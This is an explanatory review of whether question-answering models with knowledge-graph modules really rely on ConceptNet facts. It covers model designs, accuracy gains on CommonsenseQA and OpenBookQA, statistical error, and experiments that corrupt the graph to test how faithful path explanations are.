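# Do question-answering models with knowledge-graph modules use the knowledge in the graph?

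## How does a question-answering model read a knowledge graph, and what is it said to do with it?

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts stored as triples. Each triple names two concepts and a relation between them, as in (child, AtLocation, classroom). The concepts are the graph's nodes, and the facts are labelled edges between them. From about 2019, researchers in natural language processing attached knowledge graphs to language models to answer questions that call for everyday knowledge. In these systems, a text encoder, which is a pretrained language model, turns the question and one possible answer into a vector (a list of numbers). A graph module turns a small part of the knowledge graph into a second vector. A final network combines the two vectors into a score for that answer.

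Researchers hoped that adding a knowledge graph would make a language model more accurate and provide a visible reason for each answer. A language model learns a great deal of general knowledge from its training text, but that knowledge is spread across its parameters, so nobody can look up the fact behind a given answer. A graph lists its facts explicitly, and a path of facts from the question to the answer could serve as the reason. Both hopes rested on the assumption that these models, like people, base their predictions on meaningful paths through the graph, and that this explains their gains in accuracy. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) stated this assumption in order to question it in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*.

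### The graph and the two benchmarks

Most of this work uses ConceptNet, a graph that links ordinary words and phrases rather than named people and places. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) builds it from volunteers' statements, games designed to collect common knowledge, dictionaries and several older databases. This release has over 21 million edges and 8 million nodes in many languages, with 36 core relations such as IsA, UsedFor and Causes. A node usually stands for a word rather than one of its meanings, so the metal and the verb share the node "lead".

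Question-answering systems work with a reduced copy of ConceptNet, so some of its information is lost before any model receives the graph. The copy used in *QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) has 799,273 nodes and about 2.5 million edges. *KagNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) merged the relations into 17 types to make the graph denser, and *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) did the same. In the latter's list, Synonym and SimilarTo both become RelatedTo, and HasPrerequisite becomes HasSubevent.

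Most of the evidence comes from two multiple-choice benchmarks. CommonsenseQA has a little over 12,000 questions with five choices each, so random guessing scores 20%. Crowd workers wrote the questions from groups of ConceptNet triples (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018, *CommonsenseQA*). One question asks where the speaker would not want a fox. The right answer is a hen house, and the wrong answers include England and mountains. People answer 88.9% of the questions correctly. The answers to the official test set are not public, so most papers report accuracy on the "in-house split", in which Lin and colleagues divided the public questions into 8,500 for training, 1,221 for development and 1,241 for testing.

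OpenBookQA is smaller and closer to school science. It has 5,957 questions with four choices each, so random guessing would get about 25% right. Its test set has only 500 questions, so each one is worth 0.2 percentage points. Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, modelled it on open-book exams. The "book" is a list of 1,326 elementary science facts, and most questions require the reader to combine one of these with a piece of common knowledge. For example, one question asks which object would let the most heat travel through, and the answer is a steel spoon. The book includes the fact that metal conducts heat, but the reader has to know that steel is a metal. Human accuracy is close to 92%. Because most questions require combining two facts, OpenBookQA appears to be a good test for a graph module.

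### One question through the pipeline

Feng and colleagues illustrate their system with a CommonsenseQA question about where a child would sit at a desk. The correct answer is "schoolroom", and the wrong choices include "office building" and "library".

The system first finds concepts by matching words in the question and the answer choice against ConceptNet's nodes. It gets "child", "sit" and "desk" from the question and "schoolroom" from the choice. The matching is crude. For the question "Sitting too close to watch tv can cause what sort of pain?", Lin and colleagues note that plain matching also returns "sort", which is irrelevant to the meaning, and "close", which could be the verb.

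Next comes retrieval. For every answer choice separately, the system cuts out a retrieved subgraph, the part of the knowledge graph that lies around the matched concepts. Feng and colleagues keep every concept that falls on a path of two edges between any two matched concepts, along with all the edges among the concepts they keep. For "schoolroom" this brings in classroom, because ConceptNet has the path

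child –AtLocation→ classroom –Synonym→ schoolroom.

(After relations are merged, the graph module receives the second edge as RelatedTo.) The question therefore comes with five subgraphs, which share the question's concepts and differ in what each choice adds. They are much larger than the path in the illustration. In Yasunaga and colleagues' version, subgraphs average about 90 concepts for questions with up to ten matched concepts and about 160 for questions with more than ten. The useful path, if there is one, is surrounded by many irrelevant facts, and the model also receives subgraphs for the wrong choices.

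Meanwhile the text encoder reads the question and the choice as one string. RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, is the usual encoder. Its output at a marker placed before the first word serves as a summary of the whole string; call that vector h_text. The graph module reads the subgraph and produces h_graph. The score is then

score(q, a) = MLP([h_text ; h_graph]),

where q is the question, a is the answer choice, the semicolon means that the system joins the two vectors end to end, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that turns the joined vector into one number. The system repeats this for all five choices and gives the one with the highest score as its answer.

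Training adjusts all the parts together. For each question the training program converts the scores into probabilities and reduces the loss

−log( exp(score(q, a\*)) / Σ_a exp(score(q, a)) ),

where a\* is the correct choice and the sum runs over all the choices. The loss is small when the correct choice scores well above the others. It contains no term for the route by which the model gets there. A model that finds "schoolroom" through classroom and a model that finds it from the wording of the question alone earn the same loss if their scores agree.

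h_text goes straight into the final network. Aglionby and Teufel (2022), in *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering*, single out this connection as the clearest way for a model to skip its graph module. The text encoder processes the full question and answer, and a pretrained encoder can do reasonably well on such questions without the graph. If the final network gave h_graph no weight, the system would still work as an ordinary language-model classifier. The design allows this but doesn't make it inevitable, so experiments are needed to find out whether it happens.

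### From explicit paths to fused layers

Most graph modules are graph neural networks, which work by message passing. Every concept in the subgraph starts with a vector, usually one that an earlier program has computed for it. The network then runs in rounds. In each round it goes through the edges and computes, for each one, a vector called a message from the concept at one end and the relation on the edge. For the concept at the other end, it adds up all the incoming messages, passes the sum through a small network and adds the result to the concept's old vector. Many versions first multiply each message by an attention weight, a number that sets how much the message counts. In the notation of Yasunaga and colleagues, leaving aside the numbering of rounds,

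new h_t = f( Σ_s α_st m_st ) + h_t,

where h_t is the vector of concept t, m_st is the message from neighbour s to t, α_st is the attention weight on that message and f is the small network. After the last round the module pools the concept vectors into a single vector, often with another set of attention weights.

In the schoolroom example, one round adds information about "child" to the vector for "classroom". A second round adds information about "classroom", and through it "child", to the vector for "schoolroom". So a graph neural network can combine two facts along a path if it runs for at least two rounds. A sum over neighbours also contains much other information, including the number of neighbours, and training can lead the network to use whichever part predicts the answer.

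KagNet, the system of Lin and colleagues, encodes individual paths through the graph. It first runs two rounds of message passing on a version of the subgraph without relation labels, to adjust each concept's vector to its surroundings. Then an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence item by item, reads every path of up to three edges from a question concept to an answer concept. KagNet uses attention to weight the paths that join each pair of concepts, and then to weight the pairs. The Relation Network, a simpler model, came from work on questions about images. Feng and colleagues' adaptation encodes only the triples that join a question concept directly to an answer concept, or in a longer version the paths of two edges, and pools the results.

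Listing paths takes a lot of computation, since their number grows exponentially with their length. The 2020 system of Feng and colleagues, MHGRN (multi-hop graph relation network), avoids the list by sending messages along whole paths within a single layer. A message starts as the vector of the first concept on the path, and the module multiplies it by one matrix for each relation. The attention weight on the path depends on the text, on the sequence of relations, and on whether the concepts at the two ends come from the question, the answer or neither. Neither the message nor the weight depends on the concept in the middle. Although the module is described as reasoning over paths, within a layer it gives the path from child to schoolroom through classroom the same weight and message as a path between them through any other word, provided that the relations match.

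QA-GNN (Yasunaga et al., 2021) adds the text to the graph as a context node, which starts with the vector h_text and is connected to the concepts that appear in the question and the answer choice. It also uses a language model to score how relevant each retrieved concept is to the question, keeps the 200 best, and gives the score to the network as a further input. The context node and the concepts then update one another over five rounds of message passing.

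*GreaseLM* (Zhang, Bosselut and colleagues, 2022) took the mixing further. The lower layers of its language model read only the text. From a certain layer upward, each language-model layer is paired with a graph layer, and the two exchange information through one special token in the text and one special node in the graph. After each pair of layers, a small network mixes the vectors of that token and node and returns the results to them. By the top layer, the vector for any word may include information from the graph, and the vector for any concept in the graph may include information from the text.

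The four systems differ in what reaches the final scoring network:

| System | How it encodes the subgraph | What the final network receives |
|---|---|---|
| KagNet (2019) | An LSTM reads each path; two levels of attention | One vector, made of path encodings and of encodings that combine the text vector with pairs of concepts |
| MHGRN (2020) | Messages travel along whole paths | The text vector and the pooled vectors of the answer's concepts |
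| QA-GNN (2021) | Messages travel between neighbours, with the text as a node | The text vector, the final vector of the context node and a pooled graph vector |
| GreaseLM (2022) | As in QA-GNN, with an exchange at every upper layer | The vectors of the special token and the special node, and a pooled graph vector |

MHGRN follows the common form exactly, and QA-GNN adds one vector to it. KagNet as published differs from it because its final network has no separate input for h_text. The text still reaches that network without passing through any path, since half of the graph vector comes from the text and the concept pairs. GreaseLM mixes the two sources, so even its "text" vector may contain facts from the graph. This makes it harder to find out what the graph contributes by cutting one of the connections.

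The graph modules also take in more than facts. *GNN is a Counter?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists the inputs of the three older systems. All three receive the pattern of connections, the relation types and a pretrained vector for each concept. MHGRN and QA-GNN also receive a label that shows whether a concept comes from the question or the answer, and QA-GNN alone receives the relevance score. Any of these inputs could raise accuracy. For example, a language model produces the relevance score from the question, and the score then enters through the graph.

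### What the authors said the graph module does

The papers explicitly describe their models' reasoning as interpretable. Lin and colleagues call KagNet's inferences "transparent and interpretable" because of its attention weights, and suggest that seeing the weighted paths can help users trust the result more. Feng and colleagues include a table of model properties that marks KagNet and MHGRN as "interpretable" and leaves that entry blank for graph networks without path attention. Yasunaga and colleagues credit QA-GNN with "interpretable and structured reasoning".

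Feng and colleagues explain an MHGRN answer by choosing the answer concept with the highest pooling weight, then the highest-weighted path length, then the highest-weighted path of that length ending at the concept. The result is a path explanation, meaning the top path in the subgraph, shown as the reason for the answer. QA-GNN has no list of paths, so Yasunaga and colleagues start at the context node and follow the largest attention weights outward. In one of their examples, this leads from "elevator" and "basement" to "building" and then to "office building", the model's answer.

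The examples are a few selected cases. Feng and colleagues show two, both of which the model answered correctly, and describe the paths as reasonable. Zhang and colleagues compare GreaseLM with QA-GNN on a question about a bug, a windshield and the word "unlikely". GreaseLM's attention to "bug" rises in the middle layers and falls by the last, which they consider consistent with the effect "unlikely" should have. Each example is judged by whether the pattern makes sense to a reader. None involves removing the path to see whether the answer changes.

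There is also some quantitative evidence, mostly about negation. On in-house test questions with words such as "not" or "unlikely", QA-GNN scores 58.8%, against 54.2% for the same text encoder alone. Removing the edges between the context node and the concepts lowers its score to 55.1%, so the exchange between text and graph seems to help. But negation is a property of the sentence, and no triple about hair or brushes contains the meaning of "not" in "not used for hair", so the improvement is weak evidence that the module follows chains of facts. Zhang and colleagues report 69.9% for GreaseLM and 63.8% for RoBERTa-large on development questions with negation, but there are only 83 such questions, so the gap is about five questions.

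A pilot study by Yasunaga and colleagues on a different task provides a better argument for the graph module. They trained QA-GNN to answer logical queries on a knowledge graph, such as finding the presidents of European countries that have not held the World Cup. QA-GNN had a correct answer among its top three for 40% of queries, compared with 15% for a language model without the graph. This is good evidence that such a module can learn to work with facts when the task requires it. On CommonsenseQA, the text encoder can answer many questions without the graph, so training may never require the module to learn this.

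### Three things that "using the knowledge" can mean

The claim that a model uses the knowledge in its graph can mean at least three things, and evidence for one need not support the others.

1. The answer depends on the graph input. If the model received a different subgraph, or none, its scores would change enough to alter its answers. A model that merely preferred the choice with the largest subgraph would meet this condition.
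2. The answer depends on which facts the graph states. It matters to the model that the triple is (child, AtLocation, classroom), and not the same two concepts under another relation or the same relation with another concept in place of classroom. The model that prefers large subgraphs fails here, because it would give the same answer if every fact were false.
3. The answer depends on chaining facts along a path. The model arrives at "schoolroom" because children are found in classrooms and a classroom is a schoolroom, and either fact on its own would not have been enough. A model that relied on a single direct link between desk and schoolroom would depend on the facts without chaining any.

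Each claim on the list presupposes the one above it. A model cannot chain facts without depending on them, and it cannot depend on them without depending on its graph input. Evidence against a weaker claim therefore also counts against the stronger ones, but evidence for it leaves them open. The accuracy gains in the original papers are evidence about whether a model depends on its graph input, whereas describing a model as reasoning over paths implies that it chains facts. Each claim can also be true to different degrees. A model may chain facts for one question and ignore its graph for the next, and average accuracy can hide the difference.

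Path explanations need a separate standard, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, provide the usual terms. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They give the example of a system with an extra component that writes out reasons and was trained on reasons that people wrote. Its output will tend to sound right but may not describe what the model did. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when decisions are serious, as when a judge relies on a program's stated grounds for predicting that someone will reoffend.

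Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's recommendations apply directly to graph modules. The first is that human judgements of quality should play no part in testing faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. By that rule, the examples with reasonable-looking paths show only that the explanations are plausible. The second is that claims of built-in interpretability should be verified like any others. Researchers have often made such claims about attention, despite published doubts. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. They ask instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

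Presenting the path from "child" through "classroom" to "schoolroom" as the reason for an answer means claiming that the model chained those facts together for that question. If the model chose "schoolroom" because the text encoder associates the word with desks, the path is unfaithful, even though every fact on it is true and a teacher would accept it as a reason. Aglionby and Teufel add that an explanation taken from the graph module alone omits the text encoder's contribution, so it would be incomplete even if the attention weights described the module perfectly.

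## How much accuracy does the graph add in the first place?

The graph gain is the accuracy of a model with its graph module minus the accuracy of the same text encoder trained without one. Interpreting experiments that corrupt the graph requires this number, because losing one percentage point of accuracy erases a one-point gain but only a small part of a twenty-point gain. With RoBERTa-large as the text encoder, the published gains range from slightly below zero to just under five points.

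### The published gains

The scores below come from Feng et al. and Yasunaga et al. The number after ± is the standard deviation across training runs. RGCN is an older graph neural network with a separate matrix for each relation and no attention weights.

| Graph module | CommonsenseQA, in-house test (%) | Graph gain | OpenBookQA, test (%) | Graph gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (text encoder only) | 68.69 ± 0.56 | – | 64.80 ± 2.37 | – |
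| RGCN | 68.41 ± 0.66 | −0.28 | 62.45 ± 1.57 | −2.35 |
| KagNet | 69.01 ± 0.76 | +0.32 | not reported | – |
| Relation Network | 69.08 ± 0.21 | +0.39 | 65.20 ± 1.18 | +0.40 |
| MHGRN | 71.11 ± 0.81 | +2.42 | 66.85 ± 1.19 | +2.05 |
| QA-GNN | 73.41 ± 0.92 | +4.72 | 67.80 ± 2.75 | +3.00 |

Only MHGRN and QA-GNN gain more than half a point of accuracy. MHGRN answers about 30 more test questions correctly on CommonsenseQA and 10 more on OpenBookQA, while QA-GNN answers about 59 more and 15 more. RGCN also receives facts from ConceptNet but scores slightly below the text encoder alone, so access to the facts isn't enough to raise accuracy.

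All the gains in a column are measured against the same text-only score. Feng and colleagues obtained 68.69 and 64.80 by averaging their own training runs, and Yasunaga and colleagues and Wang and colleagues report the same two figures in their tables. If the original runs scored low by chance or were poorly tuned, every gain in the column is too large by the same amount.

Changing the text encoder made a much bigger difference than adding a graph. On CommonsenseQA, Feng and colleagues' text-only score rose by 13.3 points, from 55.39% to 68.69%, when they replaced BERT-large with RoBERTa-large. The gain from adding MHGRN fell from 5.2 points to 2.4 with the same change. On OpenBookQA, Yasunaga and colleagues also tested AristoRoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa that reads relevant science facts as ordinary text. Without a graph it scored 78.40%, 13.6 points above plain RoBERTa-large. Adding QA-GNN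 raised that score by 4.4 points, while adding RGCN or the Relation Network lowered it by at least 3.

Larger language models without a graph had overtaken these systems by 2021. UnifiedQA, about 30 times the size of QA-GNN, scored 79.1% on the official CommonsenseQA test, against QA-GNN's 76.1%. Current models do better. In *General Decision Models* (2026), Jev answered 89.0% of a sample of 200 CommonsenseQA questions correctly, and SII-Decision-27B answered 91.0%. On OpenBookQA, the older GPT-4 reached 91.0% in *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025).

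### The same comparison, trained again

In *SALKG*, Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa-large with and without a graph module, three times each, on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and CODAH. These runs were new baselines for a method that teaches a model when its graph is useful. In CODAH, the model chooses the best completion of a sentence, and the question writers aimed to make this hard for language models. Chan and colleagues used only the first of CODAH's five standard splits. PathGen, like the Relation Network, is a module that encodes paths. Gains from adding the graph are in brackets.

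| Benchmark | Text encoder only (%) | With MHGRN | With PathGen | With Relation Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 69.65 ± 1.06 | 73.14 ± 0.78 (+3.49) | 72.58 ± 0.57 (+2.93) | 71.37 ± 1.20 (+1.72) |
| OpenBookQA | 68.73 ± 0.31 | 68.87 ± 2.16 (+0.14) | 68.40 ± 1.59 (−0.33) | 66.80 ± 4.73 (−1.93) |
| CODAH | 83.96 ± 0.79 | 84.02 ± 1.27 (+0.06) | 84.02 ± 1.62 (+0.06) | 82.64 ± 0.85 (−1.32) |

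The gain remained on CommonsenseQA, and for MHGRN it was a point larger than in the original paper. This is fairly good evidence that something in the graph input helps on this benchmark. That may not be surprising, since the questions come from ConceptNet triples.

On the other two benchmarks the gain nearly disappeared. MHGRN's gain of 0.14 points on OpenBookQA is less than one question out of 500. The gain shrank mainly because the text-only score was higher. Chan and colleagues got 68.73% where Feng and colleagues had 64.80%, with the same language model on the same benchmark. That 3.9-point difference is larger than QA-GNN's published gain of 3.0 points, and the retrained text encoder, which uses no graph, scored higher than the published QA-GNN.

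This comparison may be a little unfair to the graph modules. PathGen's published OpenBookQA score is 71.20%, but Chan and colleagues obtained only 68.40% and suggest that they may not have tuned their version optimally. The published PathGen score is still about 2.5 points above the better text-only baseline. But whether there is a gain of that size or none depends on which paper the baseline comes from. The same problem affects QA-GNN on CommonsenseQA. Aglionby and Teufel later trained it ten times and got an average score of 70.26%, only 1.6 points above the published text-only score.

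### What a test of this size can detect

A test set is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, and another sample would have produced a somewhat different score. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n independent questions, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

The text-only score on CommonsenseQA (p = 0.687, n = 1,241) has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, and the score on OpenBookQA (p = 0.648, n = 500) has a standard error of 2.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side, or roughly ±2.6 points on CommonsenseQA and ±4.2 on OpenBookQA. The OpenBookQA interval is wider than any gain in the tables.

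A gain is the difference between two scores, each with its own standard error (SE). If the two models had answered different sets of questions, the standard error of the gain would be √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or about 1.8 points on CommonsenseQA and 3.0 on OpenBookQA. QA-GNN's gain on OpenBookQA would then equal one standard error, which could easily arise by chance.

That calculation is too pessimistic, however, because both models answer the same questions. If the test happens to contain many easy questions, both scores rise and the difference stays about the same. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking only at the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Let b be the share of questions that only the graph model answers correctly, and c the share that only the text encoder does. Then

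graph gain = b − c, with SE = √( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n ).

Chan and colleagues published the breakdown needed for a paired comparison of single runs of BERT-base with and without PathGen on CommonsenseQA. Both models were right on 46.01% of the questions and both were wrong on 33.92%. Only the graph model was right on 10.64%, or 132 questions, and only the text encoder was right on 9.43%, or 117 questions. The graph model's gain is therefore 15 questions, or 1.2 points. Pairing the results by question reduces the standard error of this gain from 2.0 points to 1.3, which is still slightly larger than the gain itself.

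The papers that report the main gains give average scores without this breakdown, so their paired standard errors can only be estimated. If the models with RoBERTa-large also differ on about 20% of questions, the paired standard error would be about 1.3 points on CommonsenseQA and 2.0 on OpenBookQA. On CommonsenseQA, QA-GNN's published gain would be well over three standard errors and MHGRN's just under two. On OpenBookQA, QA-GNN's gain would be 1.5 standard errors and MHGRN's 1.0. More accurate models probably differ on fewer questions, which would make these standard errors somewhat smaller.

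### Training runs and the choice of model

Training is also partly random. A number called the seed determines the starting values of any new parts of the network and the order of the training questions, so two runs with different seeds produce different models. A gain might therefore not appear again if someone retrained the models. Averaging over many seeds reduces this uncertainty, but it can't remove sampling error, the uncertainty about whether the gain would hold on other questions, because every run uses the same test questions.

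Runs of the same model on the same graph can differ considerably in which questions they get right, even when the average score is stable. Wang and colleagues compared two runs of their edge counter, which scores about 74% on CommonsenseQA, and found that both runs were right on only 69% of the questions. Each run would then have been right on about 5% of the questions that the other got wrong. Many of the 249 differences between BERT-base and PathGen may therefore have nothing to do with knowledge from the graph.

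Variation between random seeds is unlikely to account for MHGRN's gain on CommonsenseQA. The ± figures give the spread of individual runs, and averaging four runs halves the standard error. Seed variation therefore gives MHGRN's 2.4-point gain a standard error of about 0.5 points. The evidence is weaker for QA-GNN on OpenBookQA, where the same calculation gives a standard error of about 2 points for a gain of 3. QA-GNN's three runs there scored 70.20%, 64.80% and 68.40%, and the lowest equals the text-only average.

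Choosing which version of a model to report is another source of error. A training run produces a new version after every pass through the training data, and accuracy rises and falls between versions. The accepted rule is to keep the version with the best score on the development set and report its score on the test set. Researchers who instead pick the version with the best test score are selecting partly for luck, so the score they report is too high.

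Yasunaga and colleagues originally reported 70.53% accuracy for QA-GNN on OpenBookQA, but Wang and colleagues found from the published training records that this was the average of the best test scores. Selecting on the development set lowered it to 67.80%, the figure now in Yasunaga and colleagues' paper. The graph's gain fell from 5.7 points to 3.0, so almost half of the original gain came from selecting on the test set.

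A comparison can be uneven even when models are selected correctly on a development set, because a model that gets more tuning tends to score better. Feng and colleagues tuned each text encoder's learning rate without a graph module, kept that value when they added a module, and then tuned a second learning rate for the module. Yasunaga and colleagues tuned the batch size and both learning rates for QA-GNN, but took their text-only score from the earlier paper. Some of QA-GNN's advantage could come from this extra tuning, though nobody has measured how much.

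Development sets are also small samples. OpenBookQA's development and test sets have 500 questions each. Feng and colleagues report that adding MHGRN to AristoRoBERTa raised test accuracy from 77.8% to 80.6% but lowered development accuracy from 79.2% to 78.6%.

### What this means for corrupting a graph

On CommonsenseQA, the better modules seem to add two to five points of accuracy, although the exact gain depends on who trained the models. An experiment that corrupts the graph has to detect changes within that range, with a paired standard error of probably around one point. On OpenBookQA, the graph may add no accuracy. If accuracy there stays the same after the facts are turned into nonsense, the reason may be that the original facts contributed nothing to it.

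A model can depend on its graph even when the graph adds little accuracy. The gain is measured against a text encoder trained alone, which may already answer many of the same questions correctly. If that encoder would have chosen "schoolroom" but the full model reaches the same answer through "classroom" in the graph, the graph adds no accuracy on that question, yet the full model depends on it. Corrupting the facts could then push accuracy well below the text-only score, because the full model's encoder never had to learn to answer such questions without the graph. If accuracy instead stays clearly above the text-only score on a badly corrupted graph, the facts themselves can hardly explain the remaining advantage.

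## What happens when the facts given to a trained model are corrupted?

Raman and colleagues test whether a graph module needs true facts by giving trained models false ones. They train a model on the true knowledge graph, measure its accuracy on the test questions and freeze its parameters. Then they alter the graph and give the frozen model the same questions. If the graph gain comes from facts such as (child, AtLocation, classroom), replacing those facts with nonsense should remove it. By their standard, a model that uses graphs faithfully should not reach high accuracy with a graph that even people struggle to understand.

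The experiment uses two question-answering models, MHGRN and the Relation Network (RN). On CommonsenseQA, their starting scores closely match those that Feng and colleagues published for BERT-base, a smaller and older text encoder than RoBERTa-large. Accuracy without a graph is 53.41%, against 53.47% in the earlier paper, and MHGRN scores 57.21%, against 57.23%. Using the graph adds 3.5 points for RN and 3.8 for MHGRN, or about 43 and 47 questions.

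### Five ways to corrupt a triple

Four of the methods follow simple rules. The fifth is a policy, a program that learns by trial and error which changes to make. The right-hand column of the table gives invented examples of how each method could change one triple.

| Method | What it does to an edge | (child, AtLocation, classroom) could become |
|---|---|---|
| Relation swapping | Exchanges its relation with that of another random edge | (child, UsedFor, classroom), if the other edge was (desk, UsedFor, writing) |
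| Relation replacement | Gives it the relation that a scoring program rates least plausible for its two concepts | (child, Causes, classroom) |
| Edge rewiring | Keeps the first concept and the relation, but attaches a different second concept | (child, AtLocation, volcano) |
| Edge deletion | Removes it | nothing |
| Learned policy | Gives it one of the least plausible relations, chosen to keep the model accurate | (child, Antonym, classroom) |

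In the main experiments, each method alters every edge, except deletion, which leaves ten edges in place. Swapping is the mildest of the five methods. It preserves the connections between concepts and the number of edges with each relation, and some swaps change nothing because both edges have the same relation. Replacement also preserves the connections but changes how common each relation is. Rewiring keeps each relation as common as before but joins concepts that had no link. The new concept must already have an edge with the same relation somewhere in the graph, so "volcano" can be used as a new location if the graph already lists it as a location of lava.

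Deletion is hard to interpret because it leaves some models with more input than others. The methods alter the full graph, so if only ten edges remain, nearly every question comes with a list of concepts and no facts. RN encodes only triples or short paths, so it has almost no input left. MHGRN still has some, because each layer passes a concept's own vector forward even when no messages arrive. For example, it still receives a pretrained vector for "schoolroom" if the graph has no fact about schoolrooms.

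### How different are the corrupted graphs?

A graph could have every edge altered and still be mostly true, so Raman and colleagues measure how similar each perturbed graph is to the original. Their first measure, the aggregated triple score (ATS), is about meaning. A separate program, trained to predict which triples belong in the true graph, gives each triple a score s for how likely it is to be valid. ATS is the average over the set T′ of triples in the perturbed graph:

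ATS = (1/|T′|) Σ s(e₁, r, e₂).

The other two measures compare structure. SC2D (similarity in clustering coefficient distribution) looks at how often a concept's neighbours are also linked to each other, and SD2 (similarity in degree distribution) looks at how many edges each concept has. Both take account of relation types. If x is the distance between the two graphs' vectors of clustering coefficients, or of edge counts, the similarity is

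1 − x/(x + 1) = 1/(1 + x),

which is 1 for identical graphs and approaches 0 as they move apart.

The values for MHGRN on CommonsenseQA are below. The true graph has an ATS of 0.940.

| Method | ATS | SC2D | SD2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation swapping | 0.831 | 0.168 | 0.0062 |
| Relation replacement | 0.329 | 0.100 | 0.0017 |
| Edge rewiring | 0.505 | 0.131 | 0.0023 |
| Edge deletion | 0.933 | 0.144 | 0.0020 |
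| Learned policy | 0.314 | 0.101 | 0.0018 |

ATS separates the methods well, except that it averages only over the triples that are present, so a graph reduced to ten true facts scores almost as high as the original. The structural measures are less informative. All five methods score near zero on SD2, and a score of 0.002 means only that x is about 500, which is hard to relate to what a model might need. Raman and colleagues checked the measures against human ratings of paths and found correlations of 0.845 for ATS and 0.932 for the other two, but these come from only a handful of averages.

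By ATS, relation replacement and the learned policy produce the most nonsensical graphs. On OpenBookQA their scores are even lower, at 0.269 and 0.248.

### How much of the gain survives

The losses are easiest to compare as the share of the graph gain that remains:

share kept = (accuracy with perturbed graph − accuracy without graph) / (accuracy with true graph − accuracy without graph).

A share of 100% means corrupting the graph left accuracy unchanged. A share of 0% means the model did only as well as a text encoder trained alone, and a negative share means it did worse. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the share in brackets.

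| Graph given to the model | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.41 | 53.41 | 62.00 | 62.00 |
| True graph | 56.87 | 57.21 | 66.80 | 68.00 |
| Relation swapping | 53.42 (0%) | 53.42 (0%) | 67.00 (104%) | 67.30 (88%) |
| Relation replacement | 53.42 (0%) | 52.22 (−31%) | 66.80 (100%) | 67.60 (93%) |
| Edge rewiring | 53.42 (0%) | 52.22 (−31%) | 66.60 (96%) | 67.00 (83%) |
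| Edge deletion | 52.21 (−35%) | 51.00 (−63%) | 66.80 (100%) | 67.60 (93%) |
| Learned policy | 55.21 (52%) | 55.52 (56%) | 67.30 (110%) | 67.70 (95%) |

On CommonsenseQA, each of the four simple methods removes the whole gain from the graph, while the learned policy keeps about half of it. On OpenBookQA, nearly all the gain remains under every method, including the removal of all but ten facts.

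The paper's abstract describes "little to no drop in performance", which fits OpenBookQA much better than CommonsenseQA, where the fall from 57% to 53% eliminated the entire gain from the graph.

### CommonsenseQA: the models do depend on their graph

The results on this benchmark are evidence that the models use something in the graph. Relation swapping is the mildest method and the most informative. It leaves every connection in place and keeps the number of times each relation appears, yet the gain disappears. A model that used only the pattern of connections would have kept the gain, so the models must be sensitive to which relation is on which edge.

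That doesn't show that the models use the information in the facts. Swapping relations across the whole graph also changes the mix of relations in each retrieved subgraph. Suppose subgraphs for correct answers tend to contain many AtLocation edges, and a model has learned to prefer such subgraphs. Swapping would scatter those edges across the graph, and this model would lose its advantage too, even though it never used the information that children are found in classrooms.

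The size of the effect also depends on how many edges change. When Raman and colleagues corrupted the graph used by MHGRN, replacing the labels on 60% of the edges eliminated the entire gain from the graph, while swapping labels did so only at 100%. This is roughly what one would expect if the model needed the labels, since replacement does more damage per edge.

Some of the drop probably has nothing to do with lost knowledge. Removing every useful fact should bring a model down to about the level of its text encoder, but MHGRN falls below that level, by 1.2 points under replacement and rewiring and by 2.4 points under deletion. This may be partly because the final network learned to combine the text vector with the kind of graph vectors produced in training, and corrupted graphs produce different ones. The text encoder may also have come to rely on the graph module. A frozen model can't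 adjust to either problem. A fall in accuracy can therefore reflect both lost information and unfamiliar input, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

Four of the eight results for the simple methods are exactly 53.42%, and two more are exactly 52.22%. This is odd because different corrupted graphs would normally change different answers, giving slightly different totals. The frozen models may have relied on the text and given the same answers each time, but that wouldn't explain why RN and MHGRN, which have separately trained encoders, share a score.

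### OpenBookQA: most of the gain did not come from the graph vector

Three further tests help explain why corruption has so little effect on OpenBookQA. Raman and colleagues replace the graph module's output, the vector h_graph, with zeros in one test and random numbers in another. In the third, they keep the module but give it random vectors for all concepts and relations. The brackets again show the share of the gain.

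| Replacement | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph vector set to zero | 53.10 (−9%) | 53.99 (15%) | 64.80 (58%) | 66.40 (73%) |
| Random graph vector | 52.60 (−23%) | 52.48 (−24%) | 64.75 (57%) | 65.90 (65%) |
| Random concept and relation vectors | 53.02 (−11%) | 54.03 (16%) | 64.45 (51%) | 64.85 (48%) |

On CommonsenseQA, setting the graph vector to zero removes all or most of the gain, as expected if the gain passes through that vector. On OpenBookQA, RN keeps 58% of its gain (2.8 points) and MHGRN keeps 73% (4.4 points). These remaining gains must have another source, because a vector of zeros is the same for every question and answer choice and so cannot help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

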